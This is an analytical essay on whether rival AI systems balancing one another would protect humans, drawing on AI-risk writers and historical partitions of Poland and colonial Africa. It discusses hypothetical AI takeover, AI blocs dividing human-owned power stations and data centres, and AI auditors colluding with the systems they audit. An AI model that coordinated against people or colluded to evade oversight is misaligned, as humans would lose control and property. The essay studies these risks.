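# Whether a balance of power among AI systems would protect humans or exclude them

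## The claim that rival AI systems would keep humans safe, and the case against it

A balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no single party can overpower all the others, because the others can combine against it. The idea comes from the study of international relations. According to the theory, a state that grows much stronger than its neighbours will take advantage of them, so they band together before it can. A ruler who foresees the alliance has little to gain by attacking. The balance therefore doesn't depend on rulers being kind or on a world government keeping order.

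A balance of power does not require equal strength. According to an early *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article, *Balance of Power*, a balance exists if some other state or alliance can counteract any state that might otherwise "trespass at pleasure on a weaker neighbour". The article then quotes the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, who asked only that no state be able to "predominate and prescribe laws to the others". EBSCO's *Balance of Power*, a modern reference entry, similarly describes the aim as preventing any single state from imposing its will unopposed. The encyclopaedia's test explicitly covers weaker states, whereas Vattel's definition refers to "the others" without specifying who they are.

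Some writers apply the idea of a balance of power to AI. They picture a multipolar order in which several AI systems, or groups of them, hold comparable power and none rules the rest. They expect that if one system turned on humans, the others would have the strength and the motive to stop it.

### Why many AI systems might be safer than one

In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) calls concentration of power the greatest risk and wants AI capabilities spread as widely as possible. He would like researchers to use their AI systems to check one another's. His *Two AI Futures to Choose From* contrasts two routes to safety. In the "Singleton" future, one ultra-powerful system keeps everybody safe because the people who got there first were trustworthy and designed it well. In the "Plural" future, almost everyone has powerful AI, and safety comes from that spread.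 Naam argues mostly from history that plural societies have proved resilient and done the most for their people's freedom, while over-concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He says anyone who thinks AI is different bears the burden of proof.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues more modestly that so much can go wrong with a single ruling system that having many may be the lesser evil, provided people build mechanisms against the dangers that many systems bring. Having more systems at the frontier also makes it likelier that at least one is well aligned, though also that at least one is badly aligned. And humans who could defeat neither of two warring systems might still determine which one wins by joining a side.

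### The missing step

All of this may be true of the AI systems and still leave humans exposed. If no AI can dominate the other AIs, it does not follow that no AI can dominate humans, because the first claim only compares AI systems with one another.

Suppose there are three AI blocs, where an AI bloc is a group of AI systems that acts as one party, whoever owns or directs it. Each bloc has a strength of 100, and humans have a strength of 1. The balance holds because each bloc faces a combined strength of 200 from the other two. If one bloc seizes everything humans have, its strength rises to 101, but it still faces 200. Its rivals are about as safe as before, so preserving the balance gives them no reason to intervene. Humans are a bystander in this example, meaning a party that the balance affects but that is too weak to count in it.

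If humans instead have a strength of 150, a bloc that absorbed them would have 250 against the other two blocs' combined 200, so those two must stop it. But if the three blocs divide the human share equally, each ends up with 150 and faces 300, and the balance is as firm as before. Greater strength therefore gives humans some protection against a lone aggressor, but much less against a division on which all three blocs agree. This result fits an old complaint about the European balance of power, that it makes no difference to people who must obey whether one ruler makes the law or twenty.

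The argument that a balance of power among AI systems would keep humans safe therefore also has to assume that some of those systems would aid humans under attack. They might do so because the attacker's gain would threaten them too, because they need something that humans provide, or because they care about humans. They might also keep a law among themselves that happens to cover humans, as the economist Robin Hanson hoped.

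### Hanson's retirees and Kokotajlo's prophet

Hanson set out his view in the 2009 essay "Prefer Law To Values". He had asked his students what sort of future robots they would want, and most wanted weak, short-lived ones of low status. Experts at a workshop were more tolerant of capable robots, so long as the robots had the right values. Hanson thought both groups were missing the main point. He argued that people who must choose a new country to live in ask whether they could prosper there and whether it keeps theft and violence in check, not whether its inhabitants are stupid and sickly or how they answer surveys about values.

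He then considered two periods. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want able, law-abiding robots to trade with. Once robots are vastly more capable, people have few skills to sell and, like retirees choosing where to settle, need neighbours who respect their property. His main argument, in a passage that Wei Dai (2019) quotes in full in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, is conditional. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that they use towards humans, humans could have a long and prosperous future, on a "retirement income" that buys a "comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

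Hanson claimed that people should work for one law that serves both purposes, and that such a law matters more than agreement on values. He did not claim that AI systems are bound to use one. A reader of the essay connected the idea to a balance of power, arguing that fair law of this kind would fail under a single ruling system but might work if many AI systems competed with each other. Wei Dai thought the effort was probably futile, because AI systems that could make agreements that humans could not join, for instance by merging, would not need shared laws.

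In a comment on Wei Dai's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, expects that if there are several AGIs (AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level), they will somehow reach a deal that leaves humans out. He expects this even if they have different designs, goals and owners, and even if humans have told them to compete. He argues by analogy. A tiger cannot understand why a whole band of hunter-gatherers risks death over one child who is already dead. Hunter-gatherers who sack a village are astonished when professional soldiers arrive, paid for by thousands of farmers over several years. The peoples whom Europeans colonized saw powers that fought each other constantly yet divided up whole continents more or less peacefully. Kokotajlo writes that "a Hansonian prophet" in a Native American tribe "would have been disastrously wrong" to advise his people to register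 as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the same balance of power that kept the Europeans in check.

The scenario in Kokotajlo's comment does not require the AI systems to be friends. He allows that they might be fighting each other furiously at the time, and adds that European powers often excluded their own native allies. His scenario is the three-way split in the arithmetic above.

The comparison with Native Americans and Europeans is only an analogy, and one difference supports Hanson's position. Humans build AI systems and own the machines they run on, whereas no Native American tribe had designed the Europeans, written their laws or owned their ships. How much this advantage protects humans depends on whether it lasts.

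In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky argues briefly that a balance of power among AI systems would not help if the systems collectively had goals that differed from those of humans and were willing to coordinate against humans. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans. He supports this with a deliberately simplified estimate of how many AI systems there could be. If training the first human-level system takes 10^30 computing operations and running it takes 10^14 operations per second, the computing power used for training could then run the system for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year, which Karnofsky puts at 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population and treats as a starting point.

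Karnofsky's reply is narrower than Kokotajlo's. It applies only if the AI systems would act together against humans, and a defender of the balance can answer that rivals from different companies would not. Kokotajlo's reply requires only that the systems agree on who gets what. Karnofsky does, however, suggest in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* training some systems to audit others and rewarding the auditors for the deception they expose. Humans set up those checks and act as referee, so this is closer to an inspection regime than to a balance of power. He thinks it could fail if the auditors side with the systems they audit, or if the dispute becomes too difficult for a human to judge.

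Naam has said he would change his mind about plural AI if he came to believe that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. That test does not address the replies from Kokotajlo and Karnofsky. They are worried about what many systems do collectively, and they could be right even if no single model were ever that dangerous.

### Four outcomes for humans

"Safe" is too vague a word here, because humans could be in any of four positions within a balance of power among AI systems.

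- Protected: other parties enforce humans' rights against whoever violates them, even when enforcement is costly. In the strongest version humans are full members of the order, which means that the others enforce their rights and that nobody can change the rules without their consent.
- Tolerated: nobody attacks humans, but nobody has undertaken to stop an attack either.
- Exploited: AI systems use human land, energy, labour or property for their own ends, on terms that humans would refuse if they could.
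- Excluded without harm: humans keep their lives and perhaps a good income, while the decisions that shape the world go on without them.

Protection and toleration look alike until an AI bloc wants something that humans hold. *The Many Kings Problem*, a self-published paper, presents toleration as a reason for hope. It argues that AI populations advanced enough to dispose of humans are also too divided to agree to do it, so humans survive as a "residue of factional disagreement". That safety ends if the factions agree. The argument also assumes that disposing of humans requires unanimity, but in the first numerical example a single bloc could do it alone.

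Humans could be both protected and excluded. Hanson's retirees, for example, have protected property and very little say. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, would not call that a good outcome. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and people who want to stop them are as ineffective as a private citizen against the US military. He regards this as the end of human self-determination even if nobody dies, and he considers the exclusion itself a harm. "Without harm" can therefore refer only to life, health and property.

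### Whose AI systems balance one another

A "balance of power among AI systems" can mean two different arrangements. In one, the AI systems have their own goals, and all humans start outside the balance unless the AI systems admit them. In the other, the AI systems serve different people, and each is intent-aligned, meaning that it tries to do what the person it acts for wants. Naam's plural world, in which billions of people have capable AI, is an example of the second arrangement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also concerns this kind of balance, but among states that hold AI, and warns that destabilizing AI developments could rupture it.

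When AI systems serve people, the balance of power includes some humans, and it matters a great deal which ones. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. By his count, about ten minds would then decide almost everything, and whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans. Ten such systems could balance one another and still exclude nearly everyone alive. Kokotajlo adds that nobody can currently choose what values those minds have, because alignment is unsolved. The same ten systems might therefore serve their owners or themselves, and an observer might not be able to tell which.

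*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) instead names four actors (People, the State, Enterprises and AI) and proposes that the law distribute power so that each can check the others. The proposal includes people by design, so it gives no reason to expect that AI systems left to balance power among themselves would include them.

Whether any of these balances would last is a separate dispute. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) has formal results only for one AGI facing one unified human authority. It describes playing AGIs against each other as difficult to formalize, and warns that one AGI with an incentive to seize power could destabilize the whole system. Others expect a single company to pull so far ahead that nobody can check it. The optimists' main premise is that the balance would be stable and no AI bloc would ever overpower the rest. Even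 if that is true, what would happen to humans is still an open question.

### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody has yet observed humans living under a balance of power among AI systems, so the evidence is indirect. The oldest evidence comes from history. European powers partitioned weak states and colonized other peoples while checking one another, but some weaker peoples benefited from such rivalries. Using statistics on state survival guards against selecting only the convenient cases, although a state can survive while its people fare badly.

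Formal models are better at showing when the strong have a reason to include the weak. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), for example, models human leverage, the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to impose a cost on it. Humans' leverage depends on how much AI systems still rely on them for what they need (labour, chips, power), and on what costs humans could impose if bargaining failed. The results are only as reliable as these assumptions. Social and economic analysis covers a possibility that models of conflict tend to miss, that people lose influence gradually without anyone taking it from them.

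Experiments, incidents and tests of AI delegates (systems that negotiate, trade or decide on someone's behalf) involve actual AI agents, but only present ones, in a world that humans still run. Legal and political proposals cannot show what AI systems will do, but they specify what full membership for humans would require.

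## Historical case studies: dividing weak states to keep the great powers equal

Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of Poland-Lithuania, one of the largest states in Europe, among themselves. The three were rivals, and Prussia had fought the other two for most of the Seven Years' War (1756–1763), but they carried out the partitions without going to war with each other. A balance of power therefore does not always protect weak states, and explaining why it did not protect this one requires knowing what the balance was meant to achieve.

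### What the balance was meant to preserve

Friedrich von Gentz, a Prussian-born writer who later advised the Austrian statesman Metternich and served as secretary of the Congress of Vienna, gave the answer most favourable to small states. His 1806 essay, extracted in the anthology chapter *Friedrich von Gentz*, defines the balance as an arrangement among neighbouring states in which none can violate another's independence or "essential rights" without meeting effective resistance and endangering itself. Gentz meant this to cover every state, and Kronenbitter (2009), in *Friedenserklärung. Gleichgewicht und Konsens in den internationalen Beziehungen in Europa um 1815*, quotes his view that a state small enough to fit inside one city wall should be as sacred to its neighbours as an empire that spans lands and seas.

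Edward Gulick, in *Europe's Classical Balance of Power* (1955), also took the survival of independent states to be the basic aim and peace to be secondary. But he listed both preserving the system's members and "reciprocal compensation" among the means that statesmen used, and these are hard to reconcile when compensation involves dividing up a member. The historian Schroeder's *The "Balance of Power" System* (1975) contains the same tension, since it gives the independence and security of individual states as a purpose of the equilibrium and compensation as one way of reaching it.

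In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Hedley Bull distinguished the general balance, which stopped any one state from turning the system into an empire, from local balances, which protected weaker states from absorption by their neighbours. Where the two conflicted, he put the general balance first. He accepted that this must look brutal to a state sacrificed to it, but thought that if the strong were going to take from the weak anyway, it was better for international order that they did so without fighting one another. Little (2014) explains in *Hedley Bull's The Anarchical Society* that the balance mattered so much to Bull because he believed it underpinned all the other institutions of international society.

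In a 1966 essay, Martin Wight distinguished nine meanings of "balance of power", one of which was the principle that great powers should grow equally at the expense of the weak.

If a single small state is lost and nobody defends it, the balance has failed by Gentz's definition, but not by Bull's unless one power comes to dominate the rest.

### Compensation

Compensation was the practice of matching one power's gain with equal gains for the others, usually taken from a weaker party. *The First Partition of Poland and the Issue of the European Balance* (Schvéd, 2021) describes the rule eighteenth-century diplomats applied. If nobody could stop a state from taking land from a weak neighbour, the other neighbours had a right to take about as much. A would-be conqueror did best to offer its rivals a share in advance, because it then didn't have to fight them.

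The number of powers also mattered. According to the digital encyclopaedia EHNE, Europeans of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries pictured the balance as one weight and one counterweight, an image that no longer fitted a continent with five great powers. With five, one state's gain could alarm several others at once, and each would want something in return.

### The partitions of Poland

Poland's weak government made it an obvious state to divide. The nobility elected the king, and under the *liberum veto* a single member of parliament could block a bill. No session of parliament ended successfully between 1736 and 1763. Many Polish nobles thought this weakness protected the country. They reasoned that a weak buffer state between rival powers suited all its neighbours, and that other countries would help it against any one of them. Several French and British diplomats thought much the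 same until the middle of the century. This reasoning closely resembles the argument that rival AI systems would stop one another from harming humans.

Russia and Prussia also wanted Poland weak, but for more worrying reasons. In a 1764 treaty they guaranteed the veto so that the Poles could not easily reform.

Russia upset the balance by repeatedly defeating the Ottoman Empire in a war that began in 1768. If it kept the Ottoman lands its armies were overrunning on the lower Danube, it would become much stronger near Austria's border, and Austria might fight to prevent that. Prussia was Russia's ally and could have been drawn into the war. Frederick II of Prussia wanted to avoid this, and he also wanted Polish land. In his political testament of 1752, he had compared Poland to an artichoke, to be eaten leaf by leaf.

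A Prussian plan of 1769 shows how the exchange was supposed to work. Austria and Prussia would support Russia against the Turks. In return, Austria would acquire Galicia, Prussia would gain a protectorate over Ermland and Gdańsk, and Russia could take whatever part of Poland it chose to cover its war costs. The plan stalled when Austria sent troops into the border district of Spiš on its own. Frederick of Prussia then appealed to the balance of power, arguing that only partitions under "lawful" agreements among the great powers would stop individual states from growing too strong by seizing territory arbitrarily.

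Russia and Prussia agreed in principle in June 1771. The Austrian ruler Maria Theresa hesitated because she feared Austria would gain less than its rivals. According to Schvéd, she gave way largely because the Turks were weak, France and Britain were staying out, and she foresaw a serious war with Russia or Prussia, or at worst both. She joined in March 1772, and the three powers settled the details within five months.

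Equal shares of Poland solved the problem because each power worried about falling behind the others. Russia got a reward for its victories in a place that alarmed Austria less than the Danube did, both rivals grew at the same time, and no power had to give up anything of its own.

| Partition | Russia | Prussia | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1772 | 92,000 km², 1.3 million people | 36,000 km², 0.58 million people | 83,000 km², 2.65 million people |
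| 1793 | 250,000 km², about 3 million people | 58,000 km², about 1 million people | nothing |
| 1795 | 120,000 km², 1.2 million people | 55,000 km², 1 million people | 47,000 km², 1.2 million people |

These figures are rough. *The partitions of Poland*, a book-length history, reports that authorities disagree about the boundaries of the second partition and even more about the areas and populations that each power took.

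Even so, the shares of 1772 were unequal in both land and population. Prussia received less than a quarter as many inhabitants as Austria. But Prussia's share joined East Prussia to the rest of the kingdom and, by Schvéd's account, gave Prussia control over 80 per cent of the Commonwealth's foreign trade. The powers needed a division that each would accept as fair, which was easier because they valued different things.

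Polish reform triggered the partition of 1793. A new constitution abolished the veto in May 1791, and Russia invaded the next year. Prussia had signed a defensive alliance with Poland in 1790, but it sent no help and instead claimed Polish land as its reward for fighting revolutionary France. Austria took no Polish land this time because its partners had promised to support its plan to exchange the Austrian Netherlands for Bavaria, but the exchange never happened. When Russia and Prussia put down a Polish uprising in 1794, Austria insisted on a share of what remained, and in 1795 the three powers divided it, ending the Polish state.

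The powers outside the deal did nothing effective. In a memorandum on the first partition, George III of Britain described the three courts' coalition as "subversive of every idea of their mutual jealousies", and he wanted an alliance with France and the Dutch to rescue Poland. But his speech to Parliament in November 1772 didn't mention the partition. British interests in the region were mainly commercial, and a confrontation with Prussia and Austria would have endangered Hanover, the king's German possession. The *Middlesex Journal*, a London newspaper, more shrewdly wished that the "royal banditti" would fall out over the spoil and attack each other, which might have saved the Poles.

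### Counting inhabitants at Vienna

After Napoleon's defeat, the victors met at the Congress of Vienna (1814–1815) to redistribute the lands he had controlled. Alexander I of Russia wanted most of Poland. Prussia demanded all of Saxony in exchange for the Polish territory it would lose. Austria, Britain and France objected strongly enough to sign a secret defensive alliance in January 1815. Prussia settled for about two-fifths of Saxony and large territories on the Rhine, while Russia kept most of what it wanted in Poland.

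To make such trades possible, the powers set up a statistical committee, which agreed on the number of inhabitants in each territory under negotiation. A negotiator could then offset a loss in Poland with the same number of people in western Germany. The French foreign minister, Talleyrand, complained that this was too crude, because a Polish peasant without land or capital was worth less to a ruler than an inhabitant of the Rhineland. The committee still mostly counted people. The inhabitants had no vote on the trades. A French cartoon, which a textbook reproduces under the title *Adjusting the Balance*, shows an Englishman using his money to counterbalance the people whom Prussia and Metternich are gaining, while Alexander sits happily on Poland.

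Historians disagree about how much Vienna changed. In *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994), Schroeder argued that a competitive balance of power gave way around 1814 to a "political equilibrium" of rights, under which statesmen no longer accepted partition and compensation as normal. The historian Alan Sked replied, as Kronenbitter reports, that Schroeder greatly overrates consensus and co-operation after 1815. Gentz's writings support both views. In 1819 he wrote that the smallest sovereign state was as independent within its own sphere as France, England or Russia. But in a private memorandum of February 1815, he said that the grand phrases about regenerating Europe served to calm the public, and that the Congress's real purpose was to share out the spoils.

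The order that followed recognised every member's right to exist, which was a real improvement for small states, but it also ranked its members. Great powers had a say in all European questions, while other states could speak only on their own affairs and had to give way when the great powers agreed. Kronenbitter notes that peace within Europe also left the great powers freer to expand in Africa and China.

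### Was Poland's fall a failure of the system?

The *Annual Register*, in an account that historians attribute to Edmund Burke, called the 1772 partition of Poland the "first very great breach in the modern political system of Europe" and warned that it threatened to bring down the whole system. Gentz regarded partition as an "abuse of form" because the powers had kept the procedure of balancing, including its consultations and equal weights, but used it to destroy a state that the balance existed to protect. He thought that this abuse, along with a general slackening of spirit, had opened the way to Napoleon's domination of Europe.

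The causal claim has some merit. Prussia and Austria were busy with Poland while they were also fighting revolutionary France, and Prussia left that war in April 1795. States that are preoccupied with dividing a neighbour may fail to notice a power that is about to overrun them.

But the evidence that partition was normal is stronger. Schvéd describes plans for partition as an integral part of the period's diplomacy, and stronger states were targets too. A coalition tried to carve up the Habsburg lands in the 1740s, and another hoped to cut down Prussia in the Seven Years' War. Austria and Prussia survived because they could fight, while Poland could not. The victors of 1815 also rebuilt the balance with Poland still divided, which they could hardly have done if the balance had depended on Polish independence.

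The balance did not require the partitions. In the earlier example of three AI blocs, the blocs remain as secure against one another as before whether they divide what humans have equally or leave humans alone. The same was true in 1772, at least once Russia had given up its claims on the Danube. The balance did rule out one power taking Poland for itself. The partitions therefore look like a normal use of the system, though not a necessary one, and Gentz's definition reads better as a proposal for how the system ought to work.

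### Small states that lasted

The same system preserved other small states. When the Belgians broke away from Dutch rule in 1830, French diplomats suggested dividing the country among its neighbours, but Britain refused. The great powers instead recognised and guaranteed Belgium as an independent and neutral state. They had similarly recognised Switzerland's neutrality in 1815. Saxony lost much of its land at Vienna but survived as a kingdom, largely because Austria did not want Prussia to have all of it.

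In each case where the small state survived, at least one strong power preferred keeping it whole to taking any share of it, and was close enough to act. Britain did not want France in Antwerp, just across the sea, and no amount of land elsewhere would have made up for it. France and Austria both cared about the Alpine passes, which are worth much less to a power that holds only half of one, and the Swiss could inflict heavy losses on an invader. Poland was a buffer too, so being a buffer does not explain why the others survived. Britain had no comparable stake in Poland and no easy way to reach it.

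Belgium and Switzerland are favourable examples because both survived. In 1803 a settlement abolished more than a hundred small German states to compensate princes for land they had lost to France, and the Congress of Vienna did not restore the old republics of Venice and Genoa. Judging how typical Belgium and Switzerland were requires statistics on states.

### When rivals pay each other with someone else's property

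These cases suggest that a third party is in danger from a settlement between rivals when several conditions hold together. The rivals have a dispute they would rather not fight over. The third party has possessions that can be divided, and it cannot deter the rivals from taking them. The rivals have some way to compare the pieces, and no strong party that wants the third party kept intact can interfere.

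Suppose one AI bloc is about to gain control of a new chip industry, and two others are ready to fight rather than fall behind. As in the 1772 partition of Poland, the dispute needn't have anything to do with the victims. The blocs could settle it by letting the two that are behind take over human-owned power stations and data centres.

Many human assets would divide more easily than Poland did. Electricity, computing time and money can be split into small units, and a bloc that takes a tenth of a grid's output doesn't have to govern the people who live nearby. A chip factory that depends on one specialised workforce would be harder to divide because, as with an Alpine pass, half of it may be worth nothing.

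Blocs would also find a common measure of value more easily, because market prices already exist and they could count chips or megawatts as the statistical committee counted heads. Talleyrand's objection would be harder to answer, though. A province yielded taxes and recruits at a fairly steady rate, but computing power that a bloc used to improve itself might yield growing returns, so equal shares might soon become unequal. Blocs that foresaw this might distrust any division. That would help humans only if the blocs then left the assets alone, and they might fight over them instead.

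Strong states sometimes keep a weaker one weak on purpose. Poland stayed weak partly because Russia and Prussia agreed to keep it so, years before they took any land. People who can cut the power to a data centre are in a better position than the Poles of 1772, as long as they keep that ability and can act together. An agreement among rival blocs to limit that ability would be more alarming than open quarrels between them.

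Finally, the blocs might include every strong party, leaving no outsider to refuse a partition as Britain did over Belgium. One of the blocs would have to refuse instead. A bloc's willingness to do so would depend partly on whether it needed humans to maintain its position against the others, a question that coalition models address.

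## Historical case studies: colonial conquest by powers that balanced one another

A century after the partitions of Poland, the great powers of Europe were still balancing one another, and several of them took nearly all of Africa between them. Kokotajlo uses this colonial history as his analogy for AI. It may fit better than Poland does, because European governments treated most colonized peoples as outside the European system. Poland was a weak member of that system, a Christian kingdom with ambassadors at the courts that divided it, and its fall caused at least some scandal.

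### The Berlin Conference

In the early 1880s several governments wanted access to the mouth of the Congo River. Britain had agreed to recognise Portuguese sovereignty there, which would have closed a vast interior to traders from other countries, but the agreement collapsed after the other powers objected. Meanwhile King Leopold II of Belgium was acquiring territory inland through a private body, the International Association of the Congo, which he presented as scientific and philanthropic. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, and the French foreign minister, Jules Ferry, agreed to hold a conference on free trade in the Congo basin, free navigation on the Congo and the Niger, and the formalities for new occupations on the African coast.

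Delegates from twelve European states, the Ottoman Empire and the United States met in Berlin from 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*, they consulted no African representatives. The sultan of Zanzibar had asked to send someone. *Between law and history* (Craven, 2015) cites the historian Jörg Fisch's observation that Zanzibar was not invited even though all the important European states acknowledged its full sovereignty. Leopold's association, whose flag the United States had recognised only in April 1884, was able to join the treaty at the end.

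The *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa*, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, has 38 articles, most of them about commerce. Traders of every nation could enter the Congo basin and a zone stretching east to the Indian Ocean. They would pay no import duties for at least twenty years, and no power could grant a monopoly there. If two signatories had a serious dispute over the region, they had to try mediation before fighting. A power that took new land on the coast had to notify the others so that they could "make good any claims of their own". It also had to establish enough authority to protect existing rights and free trade. These occupation rules covered only the coasts, and the delegates drew no general map of Africa.

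In the Act, the powers bound themselves to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes", to improve their conditions and to help suppress slavery, and they guaranteed religious freedom to Africans as well as to foreigners. But the Act gave Africans no means of enforcing these promises. It provided for an international commission to run the Congo River, and let anyone wronged by the commission's agents complain through their country's consul. Villagers on the Congo had no consul, and the powers never set up the commission. Africans were at most wards under the Act, which only the signatories could amend, by common accord.

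The navigation rules came from the Congress of Vienna, which had opened rivers that separated or crossed several European states. The states along those rivers were parties to the rules. When the powers applied the same principles to the Congo, they kept freedom of passage for traders but gave the people who lived on the river no such standing.

Leopold's association became the Congo Free State in 1885. The larger powers preferred the king of a small neutral country to a rival as owner of the Congo, so in a sense their balance kept the territory from being fought over, but its inhabitants did not benefit. Leopold created monopolies in a region pledged to free trade, and his agents forced people to collect rubber under a regime that the historian Sybil Crowe, whom Craven quotes, counted among the worst in colonial history. Other governments eventually objected, and the British Foreign Office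 compiled a 265-page brief accusing Leopold of violating the "spirit" of the Berlin Act. This outside pressure took more than twenty years to end his rule, and the Congolese then came under another European ruler when Belgium took over the colony in 1908.

### How much of Africa changed hands

Europeans controlled barely 20 per cent of Africa in 1880 and more than 90 per cent by 1914, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Scramble for Africa, 1880–1914*. Some Africans foresaw this. African Arguments' *A robbery on so large a scale* (2024) takes its title from the *Lagos Observer*'s verdict in the week before the powers concluded the Berlin Act.

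European powers claimed most of Africa later, though. Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024), in *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, measured European claims on historical maps. In 1887 Europeans claimed 56 per cent of the land within 300 kilometres of the coast but only 22 per cent of the interior, or 14 per cent without the Congo Free State. Their share of the interior reached 58 per cent in 1895 and 90 per cent in 1902. The powers divided most of the interior in bilateral treaties, several of them signed between 1889 and 1894.

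Historians and lawyers have long disagreed about how much the Berlin Conference mattered. The legal scholar Antony Anghie holds that it made Africa legally nobody's land. Crowe thought its rules on occupation were almost meaningless, because Europeans had already claimed most of the coast they covered. The land figures support Crowe on the narrow question of how much land the delegates divided, but the conference could still have mattered in other ways. No two signatories went to war with each other over African land from 1885 until 1911, although Britain and France came close at Fashoda on the upper Nile in 1898. That changed when Italy attacked the Ottoman Empire, one of the weaker signatories, to take what is now Libya.

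African rulers had some say over where colonial borders ran, but very little over whether the land on each side became a colony. They had this influence because Europeans needed their knowledge to make claims that other Europeans would respect. Paine and colleagues found that older political frontiers, mostly those of African states, directly affected 66 of the continent's 107 borders between neighbouring colonies.

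### Eight rivals in Beijing

In China the powers went further and fought side by side. In June 1900 the Boxers, an anti-foreign movement, and Chinese government troops besieged the foreign legations in Beijing. Eight powers sent forces: Japan, Russia, Britain, France, Germany, the United States, Italy and Austria-Hungary. They relieved the legations in August and looted the city.

These powers were rivals. France and Russia had an alliance against Germany, and Russia and Japan would be at war by February 1904. Even so, the powers agreed on terms among themselves and presented them to the Chinese government, which signed in September 1901. China had to pay 450 million taels of silver over 39 years, with interest. It also had to accept foreign garrisons in its capital and demolish the forts between Beijing and the sea.

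The eight powers that suppressed the Boxer Uprising did not partition China, partly because each worried about what the others would take. Russia kept its troops in Manchuria, and the common front soon broke up. The episode is therefore weak evidence that rivals can cooperate for long, but better evidence that a common threat can unite them briefly. The Boxers attacked foreigners in general, which gave the quarrelling governments the same enemy. People who tried to resist several AI blocs at once, for example by cutting the power to all their data centres, might unite those blocs in the same way.

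### The standard of civilization and Keene's two orders

Nineteenth-century international lawyers justified denying equal sovereignty to most of the world by holding that only "civilized" states were full members of international society. Gerrit Gong reconstructed the test in *The Standard of "Civilization" in International Society* (1984). A state had to protect life, liberty and property, above all those of foreigners. It also had to be organised and able to defend itself, have courts that Europeans would accept, maintain permanent diplomatic relations, and respect international law, including the laws of war. More loosely, it had to give up customs that Europeans found abhorrent, such as polygamy. A state that failed the test could still sign treaties, but often on unequal terms. In China, for instance, many foreigners answered to their own consuls' courts instead of Chinese ones.

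A state classed as uncivilised could gain recognition as civilised. Japan rewrote its legal codes, regained jurisdiction over foreigners in 1899 and joined the eight-power march on Beijing the next year. But Japan had also built a modern navy and beaten China in a war, so it is hard to tell whether it gained recognition through legal reform or military strength. States already counted as civilised did not necessarily want to extend that status to others. *Seeing the Berlin Conference from the Periphery* describes Latin American diplomats of 1884–85 who opposed intervention while embracing much of the civilisational thinking behind it.

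Edward Keene's *Beyond the Anarchical Society* (2002) disputed Bull's picture of a single international society that spread outward from Europe. Keene argued that Europeans kept two orders. The one among themselves was meant to secure toleration, so each state recognised the others as equal sovereigns and left their religion and government alone. Elsewhere, the purpose was to promote civilization, and Europeans treated sovereignty as divisible. A local ruler might keep his throne and courts while a European power controlled his foreign policy or customs revenue.

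Hanson hopes for a single law covering both robots and humans, but Keene's account of European governments is evidence that the strong can follow a law among themselves without extending it to the weak. These governments applied one law to each other and another to everyone else, in the same decades and often through the same foreign ministries.

The two orders were less separate than this suggests. Poland fell despite being inside the European order, and Europeans recognised some African rights. In January 1885 the British foreign secretary, Lord Granville, described a protectorate as recognising the inhabitants' right "to their own country", subject to the protecting power's paramount authority. Under a principle that the powers adopted to avoid fighting one another, whoever held a recognised treaty with an African ruler gained all the land in that ruler's domain, so the powers recognised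 African sovereignty only until a ruler signed it away.

Bolt (2016) reports in *The Partitioning of Africa* that chiefs typically understood their treaties with European powers as pacts of friendship or safeguards against attack, while Europeans took them home as proof of occupation. The rulers of two West African empires, the Tukulor and the Mandinke, signed treaties with France that they saw as guarantees. The Tukulor also helped France in its campaigns against other societies. France had conquered both empires by 1898.

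Zanzibar came closest to following the advice of Kokotajlo's imagined prophet to rely on treaties. European powers recognised its sovereignty, and the Berlin Act extended free trade to the territory of independent states on the Indian Ocean side only if those states agreed. But in 1886 Britain and Germany divided most of the mainland that the sultan claimed into spheres of influence. Zanzibar took part in the next big conference on Africa, held in Brussels in 1889–90, and became a British protectorate in 1890.

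### Rivalry or strength?

The two main explanations for this conquest have different implications for a balance of power. If each power annexed land to keep its rivals out, the balance made things worse for the people who lived there. But if the powers conquered these people because they were much stronger than them, they would have done so without a balance too.

Rivalry can lead a power to annex territory it would otherwise leave alone. Suppose a territory would bring in 5 in revenue and cost 8 to conquer and govern. A power without rivals would leave it alone, because taking it would lose 3. But if a rival is about to move in, and that would cost the first power 6 in lost trade or a threatened sea route, taking the territory loses less than leaving it. Both governments reason this way, and one of them annexes land that neither would have wanted on its own. With these numbers, rivalry changes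 the decision whenever conquest costs between 5 and 11. Below 5 a lone power would conquer anyway, and above 11 neither power would, even with a rival.

There is good evidence that conquest in Africa became easier for European states. Bolt reports that before quinine was used against malaria, between 250 and 500 of every 1,000 Europeans who travelled to tropical Africa died. Steamboats cut the cost of transport, European states became better at administration, and the Maxim gun, an early machine gun, later gave small forces a huge advantage. The gap in military power between Europeans and Africans was widest between 1880 and 1920.

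Strength alone does not easily explain the timing, however. Quinine was available from the 1840s, yet Paine and colleagues note that officials in European capitals kept turning down requests from traders and colonial agents to expand inland, because they didn't want to pay for large territories of uncertain value. This changed suddenly in the early 1880s, when the powers began to fear exclusion. Britain took control of Egypt in 1882 partly because it feared that France would. Bismarck doubted that colonies were useful but claimed several in 1884 because he worried that Britain and France would claim everything. Craven observes that even the prospect of the Berlin Conference encouraged governments to extend their claims to strengthen their bargaining position.

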